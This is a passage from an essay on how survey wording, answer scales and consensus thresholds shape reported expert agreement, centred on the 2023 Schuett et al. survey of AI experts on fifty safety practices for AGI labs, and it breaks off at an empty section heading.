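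Scholars still disagree about the cause. Some suspect something close to hypocrisy. David Sears and Donald Kinder, who developed the theory of symbolic racism, argued that prejudice had survived as opposition to policies that would help black people. Others, notably Paul Sniderman, gave more weight to competing values, since a person can sincerely want integrated schools and also want the federal government to stay out of local affairs. People may also distrust the particular means. Many parents who had no objection to integrated schools opposed the long bus rides that courts ordered to integrate them.

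Hypocrisy among white people can't be the full explanation, because support for federal action also fell among black Americans, though from a much higher level. But people can use competing values as an excuse, and survey answers about only the principle and one policy don't show whether those values are their real reason for opposing the policy.

The same explanations may apply to support for free speech. *Tolerance for the Free Speech of Outgroup Partisans* points out that general endorsements "lack tradeoffs and are socially desirable", either of which could inflate support. One way to avoid this problem is to infer people's commitment from choices in which they have to give up something else they want. In an experiment reported in *Democracy in America* (a modern study, not Tocqueville's book), Americans chose between hypothetical candidates with randomly assigned characteristics and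 platforms, which let the researchers measure how much respondents' commitment to democratic principles counted against other things they cared about. The researchers concluded that the usual picture of strong American support for democracy "rests on fragile foundations".

Suppose an AI expert endorses outside audits but opposes a bill that would have a new government agency conduct them. She may never have wanted audits and endorsed them only because that was the respectable answer. She may want them but care more about releasing models quickly, or she may want them very much but doubt that the agency could hire competent staff. Or she may have taken "audit" to mean a review of paperwork. Her responses to other proposals would help distinguish these explanations. If she distrusts the agency, she should accept an audit by a competent private laboratory, and if she worries about delay, she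 should accept one that wouldn't delay releases. If she never wanted audits, she will probably object to every proposal.

### Fifty practices for AI companies

The survey by Schuett and colleagues may show whether the same gap exists among AI experts. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, they invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. The questionnaire contained 50 statements, 30 compulsory and 20 optional, about what "AGI labs" should do. The term refers to companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that aim to build artificial general intelligence. The researchers took the statements from the companies' current and planned practices, the literature and conversations with experts.

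On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. A majority agreed with every statement but one. Seven statements had the support of 50 of the 51 respondents, which is where the often-quoted 98% comes from. These seven included risk assessments before deployment, third-party audits, tests for dangerous capabilities, and external red teams (outsiders who attack a model to find its weaknesses).

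The median respondent finished in 11 minutes. Respondents answered about 45 statements each, so that is less than 15 seconds per statement, even if they spent no time on the definitions. Some had no doubt thought about audits for years and needed no longer. But few can have compared several readings of a statement in that time, so many probably judged the first reading that came to mind.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was small, that they had probably favoured experts they knew, and that they had looked mainly for people with a record in AGI safety and governance. They also noted that those who replied may have differed from those who didn't. The survey did not ask respondents to give reasons for their answers.

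Respondents agreed widely with the researchers' proposals, but when they suggested 50 practices that the list had missed, only two came from more than one person. Their suggestions included limits on the size of models, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory standards for interpretability, which is the study of how models work internally. The lack of overlap doesn't show that they disagreed, because the most popular ideas were already on the list and nobody voted on the new ones.

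### Are the least popular practices the most specific?

The statements with the lowest average scores were that labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models (42% agreed), should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones (57%), and should let researchers from other labs scrutinise powerful models before deployment (59%). If specific wording reduces agreement, these should be among the more specific statements.

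The statements that drew less agreement are not obviously more specific. The prohibition on jumps in capability leaves "much more capable" undefined. The statement about researchers from other labs has nearly the same form as the one about audits, which says that labs "should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models". Both specify an outsider, a task and a time. One of the most detailed statements on the list calls for an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, and 86% agreed with it. The only statement that sets a number requires at least two people to make critical decisions, and 84% agreed with it.

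Grouping some of the statements by subject makes the comparison fairer. The percentages in the last column leave out respondents who answered "I don't know".

| Labs should | Agreed | Agreed, of those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside scrutiny** | | |
| commission third-party audits before deployment | 98% | 98% |
| let other labs' researchers scrutinise models before deployment | 59% | 72% |
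| **Limits on use** | | |
| set appropriate safety restrictions | 98% | 98% |
| deploy powerful models in stages | 92% | 92% |
| not open-source them unless this is sufficiently safe | 84% | 84% |
| strongly consider deploying them only through an API | 76% | 83% |
| **Informing others** | | |
| report accidents and near misses to state actors and other labs | 96% | 98% |
| notify state actors before deployment | 73% | 77% |
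| notify other labs before deployment | 42% | 50% |

An API, or application programming interface, lets customers use a model without receiving a copy of it.

In the first two groups, support falls as the statements narrow the options. Nearly everyone wants outside scrutiny, but fewer want it from researchers at a competitor, who are among the people best able to provide it. Nearly everyone also wants "appropriate" restrictions, but each specific restriction has less support. An expert who thinks open release is usually harmless can accept the general statement because she can interpret "appropriate" for herself.

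The third group fits this pattern less well. All three statements specify what a lab should disclose and to whom, yet respondents were happy for labs to tell their rivals about accidents and had more doubts about telling them of a coming release. Advance notice could reveal commercial plans, and participants at a workshop held alongside the survey named antitrust law as an obstacle to practices that require labs to cooperate. Schuett and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have thought notification infeasible. A practice's drawbacks and its chance of working thus seem to explain low support at least as well as specific wording does.

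Specific wording can also lower recorded agreement without producing disagreement, because some respondents may not know what it refers to. Only 57% agreed that labs should adopt an enterprise risk management framework, a company-wide system for handling risks, but a quarter answered "I don't know". Among those with an opinion, 76% agreed. The statement gave two existing frameworks as examples, and the researchers suspected that many respondents had heard of neither.

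### When vagueness costs support

Vagueness may also reduce support. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the statements on staged deployment, API access and open-sourcing lost some support because they were "too general", since the right way to deploy a model depends on the circumstances. They made a similar guess about a proposal that labs register large training runs with "an appropriate state actor", which 78% supported. They had deliberately not specified which state actor, and thought that respondents might have been unsure.

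These guesses involve both generality and vagueness, which are different. "Deploy powerful models in stages" is general because it covers every powerful model, but it is fairly definite about what to do. Someone who can think of a model for which staged deployment would be pointless has a reason to reject the principle. Adding "where appropriate" would probably win their support, but it would also make the principle vaguer. So low support for a sweeping rule is compatible with the idea that vagueness raises agreement.

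The state actor is a better counterexample. A respondent might trust one agency with the plans for a training run but fear another. If she can't tell which agency is meant and is cautious, she will withhold support, so naming a trusted agency could raise agreement. Such caution seems most likely when one of the possible readings would be dangerous.

Experts at AI companies may have reasoned this way. Overall, they agreed with the statements more than academics did, averaging 1.54 against 1.16 on the scale from −2 to 2. But they agreed less than academics with registering training runs (0.87 against 1.64) and with notifying state actors before deployment (0.55 against 1.45). The groups were small, and none of the differences on individual statements was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, the people who would have to carry out the practices were the most supportive of them overall,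 but among the least supportive of those involving a government.

### "A feature, not a bug"

Schuett and colleagues say that respondents probably agreed more with the abstract statements than they would have with more specific ones. For instance, the statements don't specify when labs should act, so some respondents may have had the next year or two in mind, and others a time when AGI is close. The researchers still call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because it identifies broadly supported practices that others can make concrete.

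This is a reasonable defence of the survey as a way to choose topics. A committee deciding which of fifty practices to develop first can learn from the difference between 98% support for audits and 42% for notifying other labs, even if both figures are too high. Unlike the voters in Tallahassee, experts who endorsed audits don't contradict themselves when they reject a particular scheme, because the statement they endorsed doesn't imply any particular scheme.

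For the same reason, the survey cannot show that experts support any particular scheme. Schuett and colleagues write that the "why", "how" and "when" of each practice are "still very much up for debate", but they also suggest that regulators use the findings to decide which specific provisions to include. *New Survey*, a summary for a wider audience by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, also leaves the details to future work while recommending the results to legislators. A regulator can fairly conclude from the survey that audits are worth considering. Somebody would still have to ask experts whether they would accept a six-week audit by a licensed firm. Lawmakers who have since made some of these practices specific had to settle such details in other ways.

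### A later survey and a missing experiment

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures was technically feasible and whether it would be effective against particular kinds of risk, such as damage to critical infrastructure or to democratic processes. Three measures did best: third-party audits before deployment, pre-deployment risk assessments, and the sharing of incident reports and security information. More than 60% of the experts considered each of these effective in every area of risk.

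The second survey covered different experts, with a wider range of specialties, and asked them a different question, so its figure of a little over 60% can't be compared directly with the first survey's 98%. Someone can believe that labs should commission audits without believing that audits will do much to protect elections. The same practices ranked highest in both surveys, which suggests that their popularity doesn't depend entirely on how the question is asked. But the second survey, like the first, didn't specify who would audit what, or for how long.

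Neither survey isolates the effect of abstract wording, because the statements in each differ in content as well as in detail. To isolate it, researchers would have to randomly assign experts to see either an abstract or a specific version of the same practice. Half might see the sentence about third-party audits, and the other half a version that names the auditor, the length of the audit and what happens if the model fails. Since the two groups would differ only by chance, a large difference in support would be due to the wording.

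With only 51 experts split into two groups, a fall from 98% to 90% reflects the answers of about two people and could easily be due to chance. A better design would use perhaps twenty practices and show each expert ten in abstract form and the other ten in specific form, randomized separately for each expert, so that everyone contributed to both sides of the comparison. Each practice would also need several specific versions, since experts may reject an audit by a government agency but accept one by a private firm.

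## How answer scales and consensus thresholds raise the figure

Even if every expert read a principle the same way, the published percentage would depend on the form of the question and how researchers counted the answers. Some of these choices can move a figure by ten points or more. Others matter for a statement with 60% support but hardly at all for one with 98%.

### The pull towards "agree"

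Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser measured it in the 1970s by giving random groups of Americans different versions of the same question (*Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, 1981). In one group, about 60% agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. In a second group, 57% agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. Since the groups differed only by chance, at least 17% of people would apparently have agreed with both statements. A third group had to choose between the two views, and only 46% chose individuals, 14 points fewer than in the first group. Krosnick and Presser (2010) reviewed many such comparisons in *Question and Questionnaire Design* and put the average effect at about ten points.

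The effect is smaller among educated people. Schuman and Presser found it mostly among respondents with less schooling, and Narayan and Krosnick came to a similar conclusion in *Education Moderates Some Response Effects in Attitude Measurement* (1996). But the most educated group in these studies is usually everyone who went to college, a much broader group than a panel of AI researchers. Ten points is probably too high for experts, though it is hard to say by how much.

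Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, give three explanations for acquiescence. Some people agree out of politeness. Some assume that the researcher believes the statement and defer to the researcher's higher status, which seems unlikely among leading experts. Others are in a hurry and stop after looking for reasons to accept the statement, which people tend to look for first. Such hurried agreement is a real possibility in the survey by Schuett and colleagues, whose respondents typically spent less than 15 seconds on each statement.

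Acquiescence still can't explain much of a figure as high as 98%. Suppose a share *a* of experts agree with everything, and the rest agree only with what they support. If a share *s* of the rest support the statement, recorded agreement is *a* + (1 − *a*)*s*. With *a* at 10% and *s* at 50%, acquiescence raises recorded agreement by five points, to 55%. But *a* would have to be 95% to turn 60% support into 98% agreement. The survey's results rule this out, because only 16 of the 38 experts who answered agreed that labs should notify other labs before deploying a powerful model, and anyone who agreed with everything would be among those 16.

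This model assumes that the experts who agree with everything would otherwise have the same opinions as the rest. If acquiescence mainly affects the doubters, it inflates the figure more. If 10% of the experts did not really want audits but agreed anyway, true support would be 88% rather than 98%, which is still a large majority.

### Asking for the quantity itself

A researcher can avoid the word "agree" by asking about a quantity directly, for example by asking people to rate their health from excellent to bad instead of asking whether they agree that it is excellent. Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in four experiments within the European Social Survey, which interviews the general public. In one experiment, covering 23 countries, people first said whether their country should allow many, some, a few or no people of a different race or ethnic group to come and live there.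 About an hour later, a randomly chosen third of them said how far they agreed that the country should allow more such people.

The researchers then estimated the quality of each question, meaning the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences in the opinion itself. It was 0.89 for the question about numbers and 0.51 for the agree/disagree version. Most of the loss came from people's personal habits in using the agree/disagree scale. Acquiescence may be one of those habits, but the experiment didn't separate it from the others or measure whether the format raises support. An agree/disagree scale could record the right percentage for the group and still be unreliable for telling which members hold which opinion.

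Some people use "strongly" to express an extreme position, while others use it to express certainty. An expert who strongly agrees that labs should commission audits may want very thorough audits, or may simply be sure that labs should have some. If respondents were asked what share of its powerful models a lab should have audited, from none to all, they would at least know what they were rating.

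People can also disagree with a statement for opposite reasons. Saris and colleagues point out that a person may reject "I am generally a happy person" because she is unhappy or because she is always happy. One of the 50 statements in the survey by Schuett and colleagues was that labs should only gradually increase the computing power used for their largest training runs. An expert who wants no limit on growth would disagree, but so might one who wants growth to stop. In such cases, the agree-disagree format may understate support for caution.

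Asking about items one at a time can also raise the count. Pew Research Center asked American adults about hardships, such as a health insurer refusing coverage, using either separate yes/no questions or a single list on which they ticked everything that had happened to them. The separate questions produced figures 8 points higher on average, but the order of the hardships from most to least common hardly changed. The higher figures may well be more accurate, since people can skim a list and miss things. Still, the result suggests that a survey's ranking of items can depend less on the question format than its percentages do, which supports using the AI survey to compare audits with other practices.

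### Opinions on laws that do not exist

People will also give opinions on matters they have never heard of. The political scientist George Bishop asked respondents whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which he had invented, should be repealed, and a third of them offered a firm opinion, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019), a notice about an article in that magazine. Faunalytics' *The Illusion Of Public Opinion* reports that 22–25% of respondents had an opinion on a "1995 Social Security Reform Act" that Bishop and his colleagues later invented.

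Something similar happens with real laws that few people know well. *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* reports experiments in which answers about the USA Patriot Act, an anti-terrorism law, varied greatly with the wording and the answer options. Respondents who knew little about the act looked for clues in the question.

Experts have real opinions about most of what researchers ask them, and they seem fairly willing to admit it when they don't. A quarter of the respondents to the AI survey answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, although nobody knows how many of the 29 who agreed had ever seen such a system. On a similarly phrased statement about information security standards, 40 agreed and 7 answered "I don't know". Perhaps more of the experts knew those standards. "Security standards" may also sound good even to someone who couldn't name one, in a way that "enterprise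 risk management" doesn't.

### From answers to a percentage

Researchers have to decide which answers count as agreement. Schuett and colleagues, like most people who use such scales, counted both "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". By that measure, 47 of 51 respondents agreed with pausing the development of dangerous models, and 47 agreed with deploying models in stages. But 38 strongly agreed with pausing, and only 25 with staged deployment. A majority agreed with 49 of the 50 statements but strongly agreed with only 28.

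Combining the two answers makes less difference for the most popular statements. On third-party audits, 43 respondents strongly agreed and 7 somewhat agreed, so counting only strong agreement would have given 84%.

Researchers also have to decide whether to count "I don't know" answers in the total. Schuett and colleagues included them when calculating percentages but not averages. For tests of dangerous capabilities, the only respondent who didn't agree had answered "I don't know", so the published 98% would have been 100% without that answer. For audits, the only respondent who didn't agree somewhat disagreed, so excluding "I don't know" answers would not have changed the percentage.

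The denominator matters more for the 20 optional statements, each of which 12 to 15 respondents skipped. Notifying other labs had the support of 42% of those who answered, 50% of those with an opinion, and 31% of everyone in the survey. None of these is the correct figure, because people may skip a statement for lack of time, interest or conviction.

All 50 statements recommend some form of caution, including the negative ones, such as the one against open-sourcing powerful models without showing that it is safe. None proposes that labs should release models quickly or keep their risk assessments private. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, therefore inflates apparent support for caution on every item. Because the list has no opposing statements, nobody can measure this effect by checking who agreed with both sides.

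Reversing half the statements would expose the problem but not solve it. Saris and colleagues note that people who agree with everything would then score near the middle of the scale, though there is no reason to think they belong there, and that respondents make more mistakes when they have to disagree with a negative statement. Even with reversed statements, respondents could still support all 50 proposals without giving anything up.

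### Fifty out of fifty-one

The 98% for audits is 50 of 51 people. If they were a random sample from a large population of experts, how far could the population's support differ from theirs? The usual textbook formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 94% to 102%, which makes no sense at the top. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With *p* for the observed share, *n* for the number of respondents and *z* = 1.96, it is

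[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The 95% confidence interval for 50 of 51 runs from about 90% to 99.7%. Chance alone could therefore have raised support of around 90% to the published figure, but it is very unlikely to have raised it from 70%.

The interval doesn't account for people who didn't answer, and the respondents weren't a random sample. Schuett and colleagues chose 92 experts, of whom 41 did not reply. Support for audits among all 92 would be 54% (50 of 92) if all 41 opposed them and 99% (91 of 92) if all 41 favoured them. These are the lowest and highest possible figures, not estimates, and they require no assumption about what the 41 think.

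The lower bound is hard to believe. It requires that the 51 experts who replied include almost no opponents of audits and the 41 who didn't reply include no supporters, even though the researchers picked both groups by the same method. If 80% of the experts who didn't reply favoured audits, support among all 92 would be 90%, and if half of them did, it would be 77%. The two groups could plausibly differ somewhat, since an expert who rejects the idea of AGI might well ignore a survey about "AGI labs", but most of those who didn't reply were probably just busy.

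### 272 experts and 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent survey, for which the researchers defined consensus in advance. It was a Delphi study, an anonymous survey in which experts can revise their answers over several rounds. In September 2025, the experts began rating 24 risks from AI, including fraud, environmental harm and AI-assisted weapons. In October they saw charts of the group's ratings, along with the written reasons, and could change their own ratings. They could do so again in November. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 completed all three rounds.

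One set of questions asked how vulnerable each of seven kinds of actor, such as AI developers, AI users and the affected public, was to each risk, on a scale from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable). The researchers declared consensus on an actor and a risk if the answers met two conditions. At least 90% had to lie within one point of the median, the middle answer, and a large share had to fall exactly on it. The researchers give that share as more than 60% in one place and more than 50% in another.

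The experts reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median was 5, but in only 14% where it was 3. Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable and disagree about the middling cases.

They may be right, but the scale would produce a similar pattern even if experts disagreed equally about everything. Suppose their opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and each expert gives the nearest available answer. If the curve is centred on 3, about 87% of answers are 2, 3 or 4, and 38% are exactly 3, so there is no consensus. If the curve has the same spread but is centred on 5, everyone whose opinion lies above 5 has to answer 5. About 93% of answers are 4 or 5, and 69% are exactly 5, which meets both conditions.

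The second condition adds to the effect. When the median is 5, at least about half the answers must be 5, because 5 is the top of the scale. A median of 3 can occur without any answers of 3, since half the experts might have answered 2 and the other half 4.

The scale's upper limit probably affects the 98% figure too. An expert who would delay every release for six weeks of outside testing and one who would be satisfied with two days can both "strongly agree" that labs should commission audits, because the scale offers the first expert no stronger answer.

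Another question in the Delphi study had no such ceiling. It asked all the experts to choose, from the full list of 24 risks, up to three that concerned them most over the next five years. If each expert had picked three at random, a risk would have appeared in 12.5% of answers on average (3 out of 24). If they had all picked the same three, each of those would have appeared in 100%. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared in 26.8%, about twice the random rate, and nearly three-quarters of the experts left it out. The centralisation of power followed at 23.5%, and disinformation and influence at 22.1%.

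This doesn't contradict the consensus on vulnerability, because experts can agree that the public is extremely exposed to a dozen risks and still worry most about different ones. The contrast can't measure how much the format matters, since experts rated vulnerability only for risks within their own fields, while everyone answered the question about top concerns. It does show that a group can reach consensus on many separate ratings without coming close to a shared list of priorities.

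### How much agreement counts as consensus

Saeri and colleagues chose a fairly strict rule. In *Defining consensus* (2014), Diamond and colleagues reviewed 100 Delphi studies and found that 98 aimed to assess consensus but only 72 defined it. The most common definition was a percentage of agreement, with a median threshold of 75%. Newer guidance focuses more on transparent reporting than on any particular threshold. For example, the ACCORD checklist (2024) for consensus studies in biomedicine calls for researchers to report how they defined consensus.

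The same answers can produce different headline figures, depending on the consensus threshold. Applying three thresholds to the 50 statements in the survey by Schuett and colleagues gives the following counts.

| Threshold | Statements that pass, counting "somewhat" and "strongly agree" | Statements that pass, counting only "strongly agree" |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 49 | 28 |
| At least 75% | 44 | 11 |
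| At least 90% | 20 | 1 |

An organiser could truthfully announce consensus on 49 practices or on only one, depending on how they define consensus. Under the stricter definition, the only practice that qualifies is that labs should assess the risks of powerful models before deploying them.

A consensus rule based on distance from the median can count neutral answers toward consensus. On the statement that labs should avoid creating hype, 17 respondents strongly agreed, 27 somewhat agreed, 6 were neutral and 1 somewhat disagreed. The median is "somewhat agree", and the first condition in the Delphi study counts answers within one point of it, so 98% of respondents satisfy that condition even though only 86% agreed. Whether the statement reaches consensus then depends on the second condition, which sets a minimum share for the median answer. That share is 53%, which is enough if the rule requires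 more than 50% but not if it requires more than 60%.

Percentages and averages can also hide a split between two opposed camps. Suppose two panels, each with 20 experts, answer on the scale from −2 to 2.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree (2) | 15 | 5 |
| Somewhat agree (1) | 0 | 10 |
| Neither (0) | 0 | 5 |
| Somewhat disagree (−1) | 0 | 0 |
| Strongly disagree (−2) | 5 | 0 |
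| Share who agree | 75% | 75% |
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Variance | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Both panels reach the commonly used 75% threshold and have the same mean, but a quarter of panel A is firmly opposed and nobody in panel B is. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, reflects this difference. In panel A, 15 experts are one point from the mean and 5 are three points from it, so the variance is (15 × 1 + 5 × 9) / 20 = 3.0. In panel B, 10 experts are one point from the mean and the other 10 are at the mean, which gives a variance of 10 / 20 = 0.5.

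The largest possible variance on this scale is 4, when half the experts choose each end. Dividing each panel's variance by 4 gives 0.75 for panel A and 0.125 for panel B. A panel spread evenly over all five answers would score 0.5, and a higher score suggests opposed camps. A simpler safeguard is to limit the number of opponents. Researchers who choose which outcomes medical trials should measure often require at least 70% of a panel to rate an outcome as critical and fewer than 15% to rate it as unimportant, and panel A would fail a rule like this.

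The AI survey shows no sign of such camps. Of its 50 statements, the one against deploying models much more capable than existing ones had the highest variance, 1.36, which gives a score of 0.34. The statement on audits scores 0.07. But variance measures only the spread of the answers, so it would be zero if all the experts strongly agreed that labs should commission audits, even if they understood the word "audit" differently.

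## Why experts may endorse what they privately doubt

An expert can understand a statement and still give an answer she doesn't believe. She may think outside audits waste money but tick "strongly agree" because responsible people in her field are supposed to favour them. Survey researchers call this *social desirability*, the tendency to give answers that make us look good to others or to ourselves.

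### Others, oneself and the group

In *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (1984), the psychologist Delroy Paulhus separated impression management, or looking good to others, from self-deception, or looking good to oneself. In impression management, the expert knows she has doubts and hides them. In self-deception, she has persuaded herself that she favours audits, perhaps because she likes to think of herself as careful, and she would give the same answer if nobody could find out. Paulhus compared people's scores on several measures of socially desirable answering under anonymous and public conditions, and scores on the measures most closely tied to impression management rose the most in public.

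An expert may also go along with what she believes her colleagues think. If she does so to avoid disapproval, this is another case of impression management. But she may also treat their opinion as evidence, because they know more about the subject. Many AI researchers could be in this position. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 63% of the AI experts surveyed were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources. And 58% were unfamiliar with scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Experts who defer to specialists on such matters are answering sincerely, but the number of endorsements may then overstate how many people judged the principle for themselves.

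Anonymity removes most impression management if respondents trust it, but it doesn't reduce self-deception or deference to colleagues who seem to know better.

According to *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020), a survey respondent has reason to misreport only if she has some person or group in mind, believes that they could learn or guess her answer, believes that they prefer a particular answer, and expects some harm from giving a different one. The person she has in mind may be herself, which is how self-deception fits the theory, or it may be her employer. An employee of an AI company who takes part in a survey of 51 people might worry that somebody could identify her from her job and her comments, even if the researchers promised anonymity.

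### How a room of doubters can vote unanimously

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for publicly expressing a preference that differs from the one a person would express without social pressure (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). Kuran also explained how whole groups can do this at once. Each person has a threshold, which is the smallest number of visible dissenters who would lead that person to dissent openly (Living Economics, *Private Truths and Public Lies*).

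In a hypothetical workshop, ten experts vote by show of hands on whether companies should commission audits. All ten privately doubt it, but each has a threshold, the number of others who must object before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one expert at each. The expert with a threshold of 0 objects regardless, which is enough for the expert with a threshold of 1 to object, and so on until all ten have objected. If the lowest threshold were 1 instead of 0, nobody would object first and the vote would be unanimous in favour of audits, even though the experts' opinions of audits would be the same.

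The chain can also stop partway. If one expert has a threshold of 0 and everyone else needs to see at least two dissenters, only one person objects. In a room of 51 people, the vote would be 50 to 1, or 98% agreement, the same figure Schuett and colleagues reported for audits.

Kuran's account therefore predicts false unanimity when people can see each other's votes, dissenters face penalties that shrink as others join them, and too few people are willing to dissent first. These conditions could hold at a conference or, as a later section describes, in a drafting committee. They don't hold when experts separately fill in an anonymous questionnaire, because nobody can see who has dissented or wait for others to go first.

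### Economists and famous names

Experts can respond to authority even in an online survey. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to rate their agreement with the same 15 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. They randomly attributed the statements to mainstream economists or to less mainstream scholars, or named no source. Average agreement was 3.6 with a mainstream name. It was 0.26 points lower with a less mainstream name and 0.41 points lower with no name. Yet 82% of the economists said people should reject an argument only because of its substance.

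*Ideological bias and argument from authority among economists* (2019), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, objected to an earlier draft, arguing that deferring to authority may be rational. If economists are unsure about a statement, they can reasonably count a leading economist's support as evidence for it.

Javdani and Chang reply that if mainstream sources were simply more credible, replacing them should affect economists of all political views equally. Instead, replacing them lowered agreement by about 0.05 standard deviations among economists on the far left and 0.36 among those on the far right. This is good evidence that ideology influences how economists react to a name. But removing the name had a similar effect on every political group, between 0.33 and 0.40 standard deviations, as one would also expect if economists were deferring rationally. Javdani and Chang attribute this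 effect to authority bias, but comparing political groups can't establish which explanation is right.

The instructions may also have made participants who saw no names more critical. They had read that the researchers had left out the sources so that people would judge the statements by their content.

The sample was large, but the researchers roughly estimated that only around 15% of the economists invited took part. Javdani and Chang later ran a similar experiment on 2,735 economics students in 10 countries. According to IZA, an economic research institute, PhD students were the most biased, although they claimed to be independent, so advanced training doesn't seem to protect people from this influence.

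Attaching a respected name to a statement would still add little support if nearly everyone already agrees with it. In the first experiment, removing the name lowered agreement by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve and a name shifts the whole curve by that amount, it would raise support from 46% to 60%, but only from about 96% to 98%. The AI survey did not attach authorities' names to its statements, though respondents probably recognised some of the statements as practices that leading companies had already announced.

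### Guessing what colleagues think

People who go along with their group rely on their beliefs about what other members think, and those beliefs may be wrong. When most members of a group misjudge what most members think, this is called *pluralistic ignorance*. If most experts privately doubted audits but assumed their colleagues supported them, those who deferred to their colleagues would endorse audits and help create the consensus they thought already existed.

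Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, looked for such misjudgments in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. In May and June 2022, they asked researchers to say whether they agreed with a series of statements and to guess what share of the field would agree. The results cover 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of those who qualified. Respondents guessed by choosing one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and the team averaged the midpoints of the chosen bands.

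| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| Releasing an easily misused system is unethical | 59% | 57% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on neighbouring fields | 82% | 53% |
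| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |

Only 11% of respondents correctly predicted that more than 80% of respondents would want to draw more on neighbouring fields. Michael and colleagues conclude that the community holds false beliefs about itself and suggest that prominent voices on social media may be one cause.

Some of the gap may reflect guesswork. People who choose a band at random will guess 50% on average, which pulls the group's average towards the middle whatever the true figure is. All the large gaps in the table are in that direction. Respondents who felt completely confident in their guesses had a slightly larger average error than those who felt only slightly confident. The sample was also skewed towards Americans and Twitter users, so its opinions may differ from those of the population whose views respondents were trying to predict.

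These results give little reason to think that pluralistic ignorance produces near-unanimous support for AI principles. When a large majority held a view, respondents underestimated its size. If AI experts make the same mistake about support for audits, they will feel less pressure to conform than they would if they knew the actual level of support.

### Rewarding psychologists for honesty

Comparing opinions with guesses reveals false beliefs about the group, but it doesn't show whether people reported their own opinions honestly. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, devised a way to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. Respondents give their own answer and predict how the group will answer. Part of the score rewards accurate predictions, and the rest depends on the answer they gave:

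score = ln (actual share who gave the answer / share that the group predicted)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. If 20% of experts say they doubt audits and the predicted share was 10%, an expert who expresses doubt scores ln(20/10) = 0.69. An expert who expresses support scores ln(80/90) = −0.12.

The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who doubts audits will usually expect more doubters than her colleagues do. She therefore thinks the group will underestimate the number of doubters, and that admitting her doubts will earn the higher score, even if she believes she is in a minority. A supporter likewise expects to score better by expressing support. The proof relies on a very large group whose members start from the same background beliefs, which is a doubtful assumption for a panel of 51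 experts from rival camps.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist. The scoring rule heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise these, and paying participants according to their scores made them more truthful.

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec used the method in 2012 to study misconduct among academic psychologists in the United States. They asked whether respondents had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices, and 2,155 people answered anonymously. The researchers promised to donate to charity for each respondent, but told a randomly chosen group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were.

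With the incentive, 35.0% admitted reporting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it, compared with 27.0% without it. The share who admitted stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted was 22.5% with the incentive and 15.6% without it. Only these two differences were statistically significant after correcting for the ten comparisons. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, and the average increase across all ten practices was about 3 percentage points.

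Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, criticised the survey's questions as ambiguous. "Failing to report all of a study's dependent measures", for example, could mean hiding an unwelcome result or leaving out a trivial check that no journal would print. Psychologists could say "yes" with something innocent in mind, just as experts can endorse a principle on its mildest reading. Fiedler and Schwarz also noted that the share of people who have ever done something differs from how often they do it. If 60% of researchers have left out measures, but in only 10% of their studies, the practice affects 6% of studies. They reworded most of the questions, asked 1,138 German psychologists how often they had used each practice, and obtained far lower estimates.

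Their criticism mainly concerns how common the practices are. The effect of the incentive is more robust, because both groups in the American survey answered the same ambiguous questions. However, the incentive came with an explicit request to tell the truth, so the study can't show which made the difference. The 3 points suggest that some psychologists conceal misconduct even in anonymous surveys, but they probably don't capture all of the concealment, since some psychologists probably concealed misconduct despite the incentive.

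### Hiding the answer from the researcher

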